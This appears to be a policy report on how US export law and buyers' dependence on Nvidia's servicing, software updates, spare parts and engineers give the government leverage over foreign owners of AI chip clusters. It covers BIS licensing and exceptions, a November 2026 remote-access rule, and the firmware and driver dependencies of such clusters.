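# Vendor servicing, software updates and spare parts as leverage over foreign buyers of AI chips

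## What a foreign buyer still needs after the chips arrive

AI chips are processors designed for the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable ones, and the United States government controls where they may go. For many destinations, the seller needs an export license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which permits it to ship a stated quantity to a named buyer. The license often imposes duties that continue after delivery. For instance, the buyer may have to prevent certain customers from using the chips or let inspectors in.

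Before delivery, the government can enforce those duties by holding back the chips. After delivery, the chips are in another country, under the buyer's control and within reach of the buyer's own government. American companies still have things the buyer may want, such as software updates, replacement parts, engineers who know the machines, and the next generation of chips. The more the buyer needs these, the more pressure the United States can exert by withholding them. That need depends first of all on what goes into an AI data center.

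### The parts of a cluster

A cluster is a large number of AI chips wired together to work on one job. Its basic unit is the server, a single computer that commonly holds eight AI chips. Much of the hardware in a server is fairly ordinary. *SuperCluster B300 Front IO* (2025), a datasheet from the American server maker Supermicro, lists an eight-chip model with up to 32 memory modules, slots for ten drives, eight network cards and six power supplies, three of them spares. The driver is software that runs on the host computer and lets programs use the chips. Firmware is software that runs on the devices themselves, and a device with signed firmware accepts only code that carries the vendor's cryptographic signature.

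A buyer needs racks to hold the servers and network switches to connect them. In the reference design for its DGX SuperPOD, a cluster that it sells as a product, NVIDIA (2025) supplies the servers, the switches, most of the cables and the management software. The racks come from the French company Legrand, the power strips from Raritan and the control computers from Dell, though the parts list allows equivalents for the racks and power strips. Certified partners provide the storage. Nvidia makes none of the transformers, backup generators, chillers, pumps and cooling towers that *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) lists among the usual equipment of a data center.

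Buyers can also get servers from companies other than Nvidia. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* lists servers with Nvidia chips, along with cooling units, cabling and on-site service. A government that wanted to end all support for a cluster would therefore have to restrict several companies, some of them perhaps not American.

Owners can solve some problems themselves, such as cooling. Recent Nvidia chips draw up to 1.2 kilowatts each, too much for air cooling alone. The operator in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) put such chips in an older building without liquid cooling by placing two special cooling racks beside every rack of servers. But the trend in hardware is toward designs that are harder for owners to maintain themselves. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes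 Nvidia's GB300 design, in which the whole rack is one liquid-cooled machine, with 72 AI chips in 18 trays and nine more trays of Nvidia switches connecting them. More of the parts that can break in such a rack are specific to Nvidia, and fewer outside suppliers are likely to stock them.

### A data center with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company outside the United States gets a license for 10,000 Nvidia chips and installs them in 1,250 eight-chip servers. At four servers to a rack and about 56 kilowatts per rack, as in Nvidia's design, the servers fill 313 racks and draw about 17.5 megawatts. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, uses a cruder ratio of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which gives a similar result of 20 megawatts. For a slightly larger installation of 1,296 servers, Nvidia specifies 216 switches and more than 20,000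 cables just to connect the chips.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. Scaling those figures down proportionally gives a rough estimate for the example of $0.7–1.2 billion to build and $20 million a year to run. The owner spends almost all of the money before anyone can cut off support, and so has a strong reason to keep the machines going, with or without the vendor's help, for as long as they earn more than they cost to run.

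### From application to operation

To fill the company's order, the exporter first applies for a license. Under *Part 750* of BIS's export regulations, which governs licensing, BIS has nine days to take a first step, such as deciding the application or referring it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS must resolve the case or send it to the president within 90 days of registering it, but the count pauses for several reasons, including certain checks on the buyer and negotiations over conditions. If the buyer's government prevents a check, BIS takes that into account.

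A hardware license limits quantity and value and generally lasts four years. The exporter must tell the buyer in writing which conditions apply to it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets terms for considering sales of certain chips to China and Macau. The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and guard the site, and must list the intended remote users from seven countries, including China and Russia. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on AI models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without authorization. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment, at least by sampling, before the chips leave. Nearly all the other commitments concern what the buyer will do later.

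While the servers are in transit, BIS can revoke the license without notice, stop the shipment at any stage, and order the goods returned or unloaded at any port of call. After the buyer takes delivery, BIS can still revoke or suspend the license, but neither step switches off servers already installed abroad.

The line between before and after delivery is less sharp when the chips come in batches. If the company in the example receives its 10,000 chips in four lots of 2,500, BIS can hold back the last three after seeing how the company behaves with the first. The vendor's staff also matter a great deal for a short period after delivery, because in Nvidia's standard arrangement its engineers lead the installation and first start-up. After that, the customer owns the hardware and runs it day to day, while Nvidia provides updates and an account manager.

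### Support, supply and the off switch

Three different threats remain once the machines are running, and discussions of chip exports easily blur them.

A support cut-off ends the vendor's updates, repairs, spare parts and engineering help for equipment already delivered. The cluster works as before at first, but over time parts fail that the owner cannot replace, and new programs need drivers the owner cannot get.

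A supply cut-off denies a buyer future chips and systems. It disrupts the buyer's plans but doesn't affect the cluster already installed. The plans may be worth more than the cluster because, as the Middle East Institute notes, AI chips are soon surpassed by better ones.

Remote disabling, which would immediately stop the chips themselves, is mostly a proposal. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wanted rules that would keep a chip from starting up unless it was properly licensed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which Foster later co-sponsored in 2025, is much milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that disable a chip without due process. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for a mechanism to verify whether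 someone has illegally diverted a chip, a requirement that periodic on-site audits would meet, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). In November 2026 the bill was still only being considered for inclusion in the annual defense act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

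Tracking chips has moved faster than disabling them. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to prove where their chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and judges their location from server data and signal delays. Tracking a chip doesn't stop it from working, but it makes some violations easier to catch, which makes the other threats more serious.

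### What counts as leverage

The leverage of a threat is the cost that carrying it out would impose on the buyer, weighed by the chance that it happens:

leverage = *p* × *C*

*C* is the buyer's loss if support is cut off, and *p* is how much *more* likely a cut-off becomes if the buyer breaks a condition. *p* depends on whether anyone would notice the breach, whether the government would then act, and whether the vendors would go along. A buyer that expects to lose support whatever it does has no reason to comply, however large the loss.

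Suppose a customer whom the license bars offers the 10,000-chip company business worth $60 million in profit (all figures here are hypothetical). The company thinks that losing support would cost it $200 million over the remaining life of the cluster, and that accepting the offer raises the chance of this by 20 percentage points. The threat to withdraw support therefore provides $40 million of leverage, which is less than the profit, so the company accepts. If the company also hopes to buy another 10,000 chips and expects to make $500 million from them, the threat to refuse those chips adds $100 million at the same odds. The total of $140 million exceeds the profit, so the offer is no longer worth accepting.

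Both quantities can change. The loss from a support cut-off shrinks as the cluster ages, and an owner who has stocked up on spare parts has less to fear. Buyers also have leverage. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* points out that the Gulf states that agreed to buy American chips could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize control of the chips. A government that expects such a response will hesitate, and a buyer who knows this will put *p* lower.

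### Who is on the receiving end

A licensed operator that wants more chips is the easiest recipient to influence. It could lose both vendor support and future chip supply, and it must apply to BIS again for every expansion.

A licensed operator tempted to serve barred customers is harder to deter. If it already has all the chips it wants, only the threat of losing support gives the vendor leverage. Violations are also harder to detect because the chips never move. The customer logs in from abroad, and software that checks a server's location will detect nothing wrong. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS for years did not treat this kind of rental as an export, and only a November 2026 rule brought large data centers serving companies based in China under a license requirement. The same company can be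 both kinds of operator at different times. The one in the example starts out wanting more chips and may well become the second kind once its building is full.

Holders of smuggled chips never had a license or a support contract. Foster told Reuters of credible reports that smuggling was already happening on a large scale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls stopping it almost impossible for an agency as short of resources as BIS, because the chips pass through many companies and countries. These holders already do without official support and supply, so threatening to withdraw either adds no pressure and cannot raise *p*. The lack of support may still make smuggled chips less attractive to buy, but once someone has them, remote disabling is the only one of the three threats that gives any leverage.

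### The evidence and its limits

Regulations specify what BIS may withhold and from whom, but not whether BIS would withhold it or whether the buyer would care. Technical manuals are a better guide to what the buyer needs, but vendors write them for customers in good standing. An owner with capable engineers and no alternative may manage without some of what is described in a manual as necessary.

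Published failure rates show how fast chips and other parts break, but the operators who publish them can usually get replacements. Applying these rates to a cluster that its vendor has abandoned therefore requires assumptions about spare parts and about cannibalization, the practice of taking working parts from broken machines to keep others running. Cases in which computing equipment actually lost vendor support avoid that problem, but the equipment and the owner's skills may differ from those in a modern AI data center.

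Airliners and weapons offer much longer records of suppliers withholding maintenance, but those records probably overstate the effect on a data center. An airline may have to ground an aircraft because it lacks one part, while a cluster that has lost 50 of its 10,000 chips can keep running on the rest. The history of revoked licenses bears on *p* because it shows how often the United States has followed through on its threats. That history is skewed, because a government never has to carry out a threat that works, so successful threats are harder to find than failed ones.

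## What export law lets the government withdraw

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control goods, software and technical information. According to BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead without a license unless the regulations "affirmatively state such a requirement". The government's power over support for installed chips therefore depends on which kinds of support the regulations cover and how easily BIS can withdraw permissions it has given.

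### Revoking the license

Section 750.8 of the regulations lets BIS revoke or suspend all or part of any license without notice, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. When it amended the section, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) explained that it could revoke a license to prevent exports in which the United States later acquires an interest, including a foreign policy interest, so a dispute with the buyer's government would be enough.

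Revoking an export license stops only future shipments. The exporter's one remaining duty under section 750.8 is to keep its records. Earlier deliveries remain lawful, and the standing permissions for spare parts and bug fixes depend on whether the original export was lawful, not on whether the license is still in force. On a plain reading, a vendor could therefore keep repairing a compliant buyer's servers after BIS revoked the license for the rest of the order, and BIS would have to take further action to stop the repairs.

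Under BIS's licensing rules, however, a license is void from the day it was issued if anyone made a false or misleading statement in the application or its supporting documents. If the 10,000-chip company had kept a planned Chinese customer out of the papers the exporter filed, all its chips would count as unlicensed exports, and the permissions for servicing them would no longer apply.

License conditions can also lapse. If BIS later allows exports of the same chip without a license, existing owners no longer have to follow conditions that wouldn't apply to such an export. A government that relaxes its controls to increase sales of an older chip therefore also frees that chip's existing owners from those conditions.

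### Measures against one exporter or one buyer

Vendors provide much routine support under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain items without applying for a license. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke these without notice too, according to its *License Exceptions*. It can also tell an exporter to notify it before using one. BIS could therefore make Nvidia report every replacement part bound for a particular country without banning any of them.

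BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for a transaction that did not need one before. These letters take effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish them or amend the regulations first. They can cover support as well as hardware. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed a letter that required a license to export its A100 and H100 chips, and technology to support them, to China and Russia.

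Other measures target individual buyers. The mildest is the Unverified List, which covers foreign companies whose good faith BIS has been unable to confirm, often because it could not complete an inspection. Exporters can still sell to a listed company, but they can't use any license exception. A buyer that turned inspectors away could lose the license exceptions that made it easier to get parts and updates before anyone had proved that it broke a condition.

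The Entity List is harsher. Exporters need a license to supply the foreign companies and other parties it names, typically for everything subject to the regulations, including ordinary fans and cables. BIS often reviews license applications with a presumption of denial, and no license exception applies unless the party's entry on the list allows it.

A denial order goes further because it also covers repair work. The standard terms in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbid others to service American exports that the denied person owns, possesses or controls, and count installation, maintenance, repair, modification and testing as servicing. Denial orders often follow a conviction or an administrative case, but BIS can issue a temporary one without either. The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* lists temporary denial orders alongside revoking licenses and limiting license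 exceptions. BIS uses them to prevent an imminent violation, and a first order can last up to 180 days.

A denial order is therefore the most complete way to cut off support, and revoking a license is the least complete. Public discussion tends to focus on revocation, perhaps because it is the natural penalty for breaking a license's terms.

### The ban on servicing after a violation

Unlike these measures, General Prohibition Ten applies without a decision by BIS. It forbids anyone to buy, store, use, sell, move or "otherwise service" an item subject to the regulations with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Breaking a license condition counts as a violation. The ban applies to foreigners as well as Americans, as BIS's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported* confirms.

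If the 10,000-chip company rents servers to a customer that its license bars, and Nvidia finds out, Nvidia may not repair those servers without permission from BIS, even if BIS doesn't know about the rental. The same rule applies to Supermicro or a local repair firm that knows about it. None of them can use a license exception, because BIS's rules make exceptions unavailable for anything that General Prohibition Ten or a denial order forbids.

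The ban covers use, so in principle the company can't even run the chips. But American officials can't enter a data center abroad and shut it down, so this part of the ban depends on the buyer's fear of further penalties. The ban on servicing has more force in practice because it falls on vendors with a lot of business in the United States to lose.

The ban depends on what the vendor knows. The regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a vendor can't safely ignore strong signs of a breach. But remote rentals may leave no such signs, and the vendor has little commercial reason to look for them. It is also unclear which chips the ban covers after a breach. If the company unlawfully rented out 500 of its 10,000 chips, one vendor might still service the other 9,500, while a more cautious one would stop work on the whole site.

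BIS's handling of one group of chips suggests that it may not want the ban to take full effect. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, even when the chips go to those companies' data centers elsewhere. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, and some companies then asked whether the older requirement had also lapsed. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, stated that the older requirement still applied.

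If exporters had sent such chips without a license in the meantime, General Prohibition Ten would have barred anyone who knew of the violation from servicing them. BIS softened this by writing that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise followed the regulations to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing AI chips. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the relief as limited and temporary.

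The guidance is worded so that BIS can end the relief whenever it likes, so the threat remains. Still, BIS could have made it risky to service doubtful chips, and it chose to reassure the people running them. After reading the guidance, a buyer would probably lower its estimate of *p*, the amount by which a breach raises its chance of losing support.

### Replacement parts

Most repairs for a buyer in good standing need no new license. Because trade is allowed by default, ordinary server parts such as fans and power supplies generally need no license for most destinations, and an owner can stockpile them. Controlled parts, especially the AI chips themselves, need a license or an exception.

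The exception for repairs is License Exception RPL. The August 2026 text, in the eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, lets exporters replace parts one for one in equipment that reached its owner lawfully. The new part must be for an immediate repair and may not improve the equipment's performance, so a vendor can't install a faster chip as a repair. The old part must be destroyed or returned to the supplier, and the buyer must not have violated the conditions of the original authorization.

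BIS can limit License Exception RPL by writing into the original license that later replacements will need their own license. The vendor would then have to apply to BIS to replace each failed chip. This would give BIS much finer control than revoking the license, because it could speed up or slow down repairs according to how the buyer behaved.

Exporters also can't use RPL to send parts abroad as spares for future use, except to refill a stock that BIS authorized along with the original equipment. If the company's license allowed it 200 spare chips, the vendor could replace each spare as the company used it, but could not raise the stock to 500. So when BIS approves a cluster, it also decides roughly how many controlled spares the owner will have on hand if support ever stops. A generous allowance somewhat reduces the government's leverage.

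The RPL exception also depends on the size of the part. It covers a circuit board with its components mounted, but not a "major subsystem" made up of several such assemblies. Replacing one failed AI chip module looks like an ordinary repair. It is debatable whether the exception also covers a server's whole eight-chip assembly or a compute tray from a liquid-cooled rack.

When a whole machine is defective, a separate part of RPL allows the vendor to replace it, but not if it has worn out from normal use. For a group of countries that raise national security concerns, apart from China, the exporter must replace it within the warranty period or within 12 months of shipment, whichever is shorter. The vendor may also take equipment back for repair and return it, but for that same group the exporter must be the original licensee, and neither the user nor the use may have changed. A company that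 has begun serving a new class of customers might fail that last condition even if none of them is on a list of barred parties.

### Software and advice

If a program's classification is not controlled for the buyer's destination, the vendor needs no permission to update it. For controlled software, the relevant exception is License Exception TSU. The June 2026 text of the eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* lets a vendor send error corrections to the same recipient that lawfully received the original program, provided that they don't "enhance the functional capacities" of the program. It also lets the vendor send the minimum software needed to operate lawfully exported equipment, in compiled form.

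A patch for a security flaw fits easily within this. A driver release that lets an old chip run a new kind of program is more doubtful, since the new capability may be why the owner wants it. Vendors often put repairs and new functions in the same release. If the driver is controlled software, the vendor would have to prepare a separate repair-only version, apply for a license, or argue that the new functions were not a real enhancement.

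BIS has deliberately kept this route open for AI chips. The December 2025 version of its list allowed only a handful of exceptions for the chips and their associated software when they were going to many sensitive destinations, or to companies based in China wherever they operate. Those exceptions included RPL and the parts of TSU that cover operation and bug fixes, but not the part of TSU for mass-market software. The government restricted the sale of new machines much more tightly than the upkeep of machines it had already approved.

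A license key, the code that lets a customer use software or hardware, needs the same level of authorization as the product it unlocks, according to the text of BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) reproduced by CustomsMobile. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* notes that this includes keys that renew an existing right of use. Each renewal of a software subscription therefore gives the government another chance to cut off the customer. If BIS put a customer on the Entity List in the middle of a subscription, the vendor would need an export license to send the next key, even though the program was already on the customer's servers.

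The government has the least control over published software. The regulations do not apply to most programs that their makers release to the public without restricting redistribution, including most open-source code, so even a company on the Entity List can download them. Software that is free to download isn't always published in this sense, because the owner's terms may forbid users to pass it on. An open-source driver is therefore much harder to withdraw than a proprietary one offered at no charge.

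Engineers' advice can be an export too. BIS's definition of release covers spoken or written exchanges that give controlled technology to a foreigner, whether in the United States or abroad. TSU permits the minimum information needed to install, operate, check and repair lawfully exported equipment, and training limited to those tasks. BIS's General Technology Note excludes information for developing or producing the equipment. An Nvidia engineer can explain over the phone how to find and replace a failed board, but not how to manufacture one. Physical work that passes on no controlled information generally needs no license, though a denial order or General Prohibition Ten can forbid it.

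The table summarizes the law on controlled AI chips delivered lawfully to a buyer that has complied with its conditions. It does not account for the new end-use rule of November 2026.

| Form of support | Does it need a license? | How the government can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed AI chip | Usually not, under RPL | Require a license for replacements from the start, or withdraw RPL |
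| Adding AI chips to a stock of spares | Yes, unless the original license included them | Refuse the license |
| Ordinary parts, such as fans | Usually not | Entity List or denial order |
| Bug fixes for controlled software | No, under TSU | Withdraw TSU, or use the Entity List or a denial order |
| Updates that add functions to controlled software | Generally yes | Refuse the license |
| Software license keys | Same as for the product they unlock | Same as for that product |
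| Published and open-source software | No | Export controls mostly do not apply |
| Instructions for operation and repair | No, under TSU | Withdraw TSU, or use the Entity List or a denial order |
| Hands-on repair without controlled information | Usually not | Denial order |

General Prohibition Ten bars a vendor from servicing the chips once the vendor knows of a violation connected with them, regardless of the entry in the table's second column.

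### The November 2026 rule

The rule that requires a license for large-scale rentals to Chinese companies took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

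The new section 744.24 requires a license to export or transfer AI chips when the sender knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

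"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip can do the arithmetic typical of AI:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

*M* is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Multiplying by *b* stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

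Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The newer B200 can perform about 1,125 trillion and has a TPP of 36,000, while the older A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. It therefore takes about 760 H100s, 333 B200s or 2,400 A100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. If the 10,000-chip company had bought B200s, it would cross the threshold by giving Chinese customers 42 of its 1,250 servers, just over three percent of its capacity.

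TPP measures computing speed, not the total amount of computation. A customer using 300 B200s for a year would stay below the threshold, while one using 1,000 for a day would exceed it, even though the first would get over a hundred times as much computation. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because BIS counts data centers that share resources and workloads together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

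Under the rule, if a data center starts providing this much computing power to the listed companies after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get a license, even if it took no part in the original export. The legal basis is that the regulations count a change in an item's use within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer, so installed chips can come under a new license requirement without being moved.

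The rule sets different terms for data centers that were already serving such customers. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty is a supply cut-off, and BIS does not threaten to make them return the chips or switch them off. An operator that wants no more chips therefore has less reason to worry about the penalty.

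The penalty's effect on support depends on what counts as a future export, which the preamble doesn't specify. A replacement chip is an export, as is a new version of a controlled program, and Morrison Foerster reports that section 744.24 covers associated software and technology along with the hardware. If BIS reads "future export" broadly, the penalty would gradually cut off support too. If BIS means only new orders, the operator could keep repairing what it has.

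The license exceptions may not help the operator here. They excuse exporters from license requirements that are based on the type of item and its destination. For requirements based on how the buyer will use an item, such as the one in Section 744.24, BIS's rules refer exporters to the particular control to see whether any exception applies. A vendor that knows a data center serves Chinese companies above the threshold therefore can't assume that the RPL exception covers a replacement chip, even though it would cover the same chip for a neighboring data center without such customers.

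The rule also makes repairs in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil more dependent on BIS. BIS now requires a license to send AI chips to these countries because of the risk of diversion, but it exempts companies based in the United States that meet certain reporting requirements. Before the rule, a vendor could generally send a replacement chip to a local company there without a license or license exception. Now it needs one or the other, and BIS can withdraw either.

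Lawyers doubt that BIS can apply the rule as far back as it wants. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* recounts that BIS took a permissive view of such rentals in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. Operators therefore have a good argument that a data center that signed up a Chinese customer in 2025 could reasonably have relied on those statements.

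Whether General Prohibition Ten applies depends on whether the earlier rentals were violations when they began. If they were, a vendor that knows about them may not service the chips today. If they were lawful, the vendor is much safer, at least until the 90 days run out. After that, BIS might argue that continuing the rentals without a license is a new violation, and the operator might answer that it hasn't transferred anything, since neither the customer nor the use has changed. An operator that takes on its first Chinese customer now couldn't make that argument. If it crosses the threshold without a license, it violates the new rule, and any vendor that learns of the violation must stop servicing the chips.

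BIS also has stronger penalties available. In the rule's preamble, it says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system as possible consequences. For foreign companies involved in evasion, it mentions the Entity List and temporary export prohibitions. Either measure could stop controlled parts and proprietary updates as well as new chips, which the 90-day clause alone does not clearly do.

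## What the technical documents show about dependence on Nvidia

BIS can order vendors to stop supporting a cluster, but the order does the owner little harm at first if everything already installed keeps working, which depends on how Nvidia built and licensed each component. The table lists what an owner may need from Nvidia or its partners after delivery. "Offline" means running the last version installed, with no further contact with Nvidia.

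| Dependency | Works offline? | Expires? | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | No | Anyone can maintain the open-source part, but only Nvidia makes the rest |
| CUDA libraries | Yes | No, though Nvidia can end the license terms | Open-source projects, in part |
| Signed firmware | Yes | No | None |
| Software managing links between chips | Yes | No | None |
| Virtualization software | Yes, with a license server on site | Yes | Other ways of dividing chips exist |
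| Nvidia AI Enterprise subscription | Mostly | Yes | Open-source projects, for much of it |
| Warranty replacement | No | Yes | Server makers, while their stocks last |
| Field engineers | No | With the service contract | Server makers, local firms and the owner's staff |

If the 10,000-chip company disconnected its cluster from the internet tonight, nearly all of it could run the same jobs tomorrow.

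### Drivers, libraries and links between chips

Nvidia offers its data-center drivers as free downloads, and an installed driver runs without authorization from Nvidia. The company groups drivers into branches and stops fixing each branch after a set period, about one year for most and three years for long-term branches. After that, the driver still works but gets no fixes for newly found flaws.

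An old driver limits which new programs the owner can run. Programs use the chip through CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and each CUDA release needs a minimum driver version. Nvidia has made this limit fairly loose. A program built with a later release in the same numbered series can generally run on a driver from earlier in the series, and for data-center chips Nvidia provides packages that let some older drivers work with a newer series. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the manual for a monitoring program that became generally available in 2026, lists version 510, which dates from 2022, as the oldest driver the program supports.

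Even customers in good standing eventually lose support for their chips in new software releases. CUDA 13, released in 2025, dropped support for the Volta chips that Nvidia had launched in 2017. A support cut-off makes this happen sooner, and it does the most harm when the chips are new and the owner expects to run several more generations of AI models on them.

Outsiders could maintain part of Nvidia's driver. Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and its Blackwell chips require this open version. A chip owner's programmers could therefore keep that part working as Linux changes. The part that prepares programs for the chip and the firmware that the driver loads at start-up remain proprietary. Volunteers have written open-source drivers for Nvidia chips, but these don't run CUDA programs and, on recent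 chips, still rely on Nvidia's firmware.

CUDA also includes libraries of ready-made routines, such as those for multiplying matrices. Nvidia's terms have let it end the agreement if it stops offering the software in a country. An owner there would lose the legal right to use its copies, but they have no expiry date and would still run. Losing that right might worry a cloud company with foreign lenders and customers, but would probably matter less to an operator already breaking its export license.

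The most common frameworks for building AI models, such as PyTorch, are open source and come from outside Nvidia. Nvidia publishes the source code of NCCL, its library for passing data between chips. Skilled programmers can write substitutes for many of Nvidia's closed-source routines, though the substitutes may be slower and still need Nvidia's driver.

The software that manages the links between chips is harder to replace. In an eight-chip server, switch chips connect the AI chips to one another, and a program called Fabric Manager sets up the routes when the server starts. CUDA programs can't run until it has done so. Fabric Manager is free and works offline, but its version must match the driver's. An owner that stops updating both at the same time will still have matching versions, but one that somehow obtained a newer driver would also need the Fabric Manager that matches it.

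### Why old firmware keeps running

A signature check gives Nvidia complete control over new firmware but very little over firmware already installed. Nvidia signs firmware with a private key, a secret number used to compute a signature from the file's exact contents. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. Changing even one character of the file invalidates its signature, so only someone with the private key can issue a new version that works.

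At start-up the device applies two tests:

Verify(*K*, *F*, *s*) = true and *v* ≥ *v*₀

*K* is the public key, *F* is the firmware, *s* is its signature, *v* is its version number, and *v*₀ is the lowest version the device accepts. Neither test depends on the date or a connection to Nvidia, so firmware that passes does not later fail just because time has passed or the device is offline.

The second test, rollback protection, prevents the device from returning to firmware versions that Nvidia has retired. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the minimum version, *v*₀, as a ratchet that can rise but never fall. It rises on the device itself, usually when the owner installs an update. If updates stop arriving, the minimum stays where it was and the device still accepts the old firmware.

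The Nvidia product brief that Petrie quotes lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation for one version of the H100. Key revocation makes a device reject signatures from a key that Nvidia no longer considers safe. It requires a change on the device, so withdrawing a key does not by itself stop a chip that is already abroad.

The owner depends on Nvidia only when it needs something new. If researchers find a security flaw in the firmware, even skilled engineers working for the owner can't fix it. A replacement part may also need firmware that the rest of the server doesn't have.

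### Subscriptions, warranties and engineers

Nvidia's virtualization software requires a subscription that expires. The software lets several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, share one chip. Each virtual machine must borrow a license from a license server and renew it regularly. A virtual machine without a license starts at full speed and then slows down in stages. The chip's owner can run the license server in its own building, so the licenses don't depend on an internet connection, but the owner must still renew the subscription. A renewal key needs the same export authorization as the software it unlocks, so BIS could block the renewal by restricting the software.

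How much this matters depends on the owner's business. A cloud company that rents out fractions of chips would have to reorganize its service, but a company that trains large models uses whole servers and may never have bought the virtualization software. Owners can also split many of Nvidia's data-center chips into as many as seven parts without it.

Nvidia AI Enterprise is a broader subscription that combines tested versions of AI programs with access to support staff. On servers that don't use the virtualization software, a buyer who lets the subscription lapse mainly loses access to support and new versions.

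Warranties normally last a few years. Nvidia honors them for complete systems it sells itself, while buyers of Supermicro servers generally claim through Supermicro. New AI chips still have to come from Nvidia, so a server maker can replace failed ones only until its stock runs out. How soon that matters depends on the annual failure rate. Workshops in China already repair some chips without Nvidia's help.

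Once Nvidia's engineers have installed the cluster, the owner's staff can swap parts and run tests, partly with tools that no one can withdraw. Nvidia's description of its monitoring service lists GPUd and DCGM, two programs that check chips for faults, as open source. The company also draws on experience from running hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud. An operator with 10,000 chips will encounter some rare faults for the first time that Nvidia has already seen dozens of times, and these would be harder to fix without Nvidia's engineers.

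### From an eight-chip server to a 72-chip rack

Nvidia mainly supplies one large assembly for an eight-chip server, which holds the AI chips and the switch chips that connect them. The server maker adds processors from Intel or AMD and ordinary parts, most of which the owner can buy elsewhere. Technicians can remove and work on a failed server while the rest of the cluster keeps running.

Nvidia supplies much more of the 72-chip rack. Each of the 18 compute trays holds four AI chips and two Grace processors, which Nvidia also designs and which replace Intel or AMD processors. The processor's memory is permanently attached to the same board, so a memory fault may require a whole new board, whereas a technician could fix it in an ordinary server with a new memory module.

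A switch fault also affects more chips in a 72-chip rack than in an eight-chip server, where a failed switch chip affects at most eight AI chips. Every AI chip in the rack has one link to each of the 18 switch chips, which are housed in nine trays. If one tray fails, all 72 AI chips lose two of their 18 links, or a ninth of their capacity for exchanging data with one another. Whether they can keep working at reduced speed depends on Nvidia's link-management software, which handles the whole rack as one system.

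The rack is easier to maintain in one respect, because removing a compute tray idles only four chips, while removing a whole server idles eight. The 10,000-chip company would have 2,500 such trays in 139 racks, and could use working boards from failed trays to repair others.

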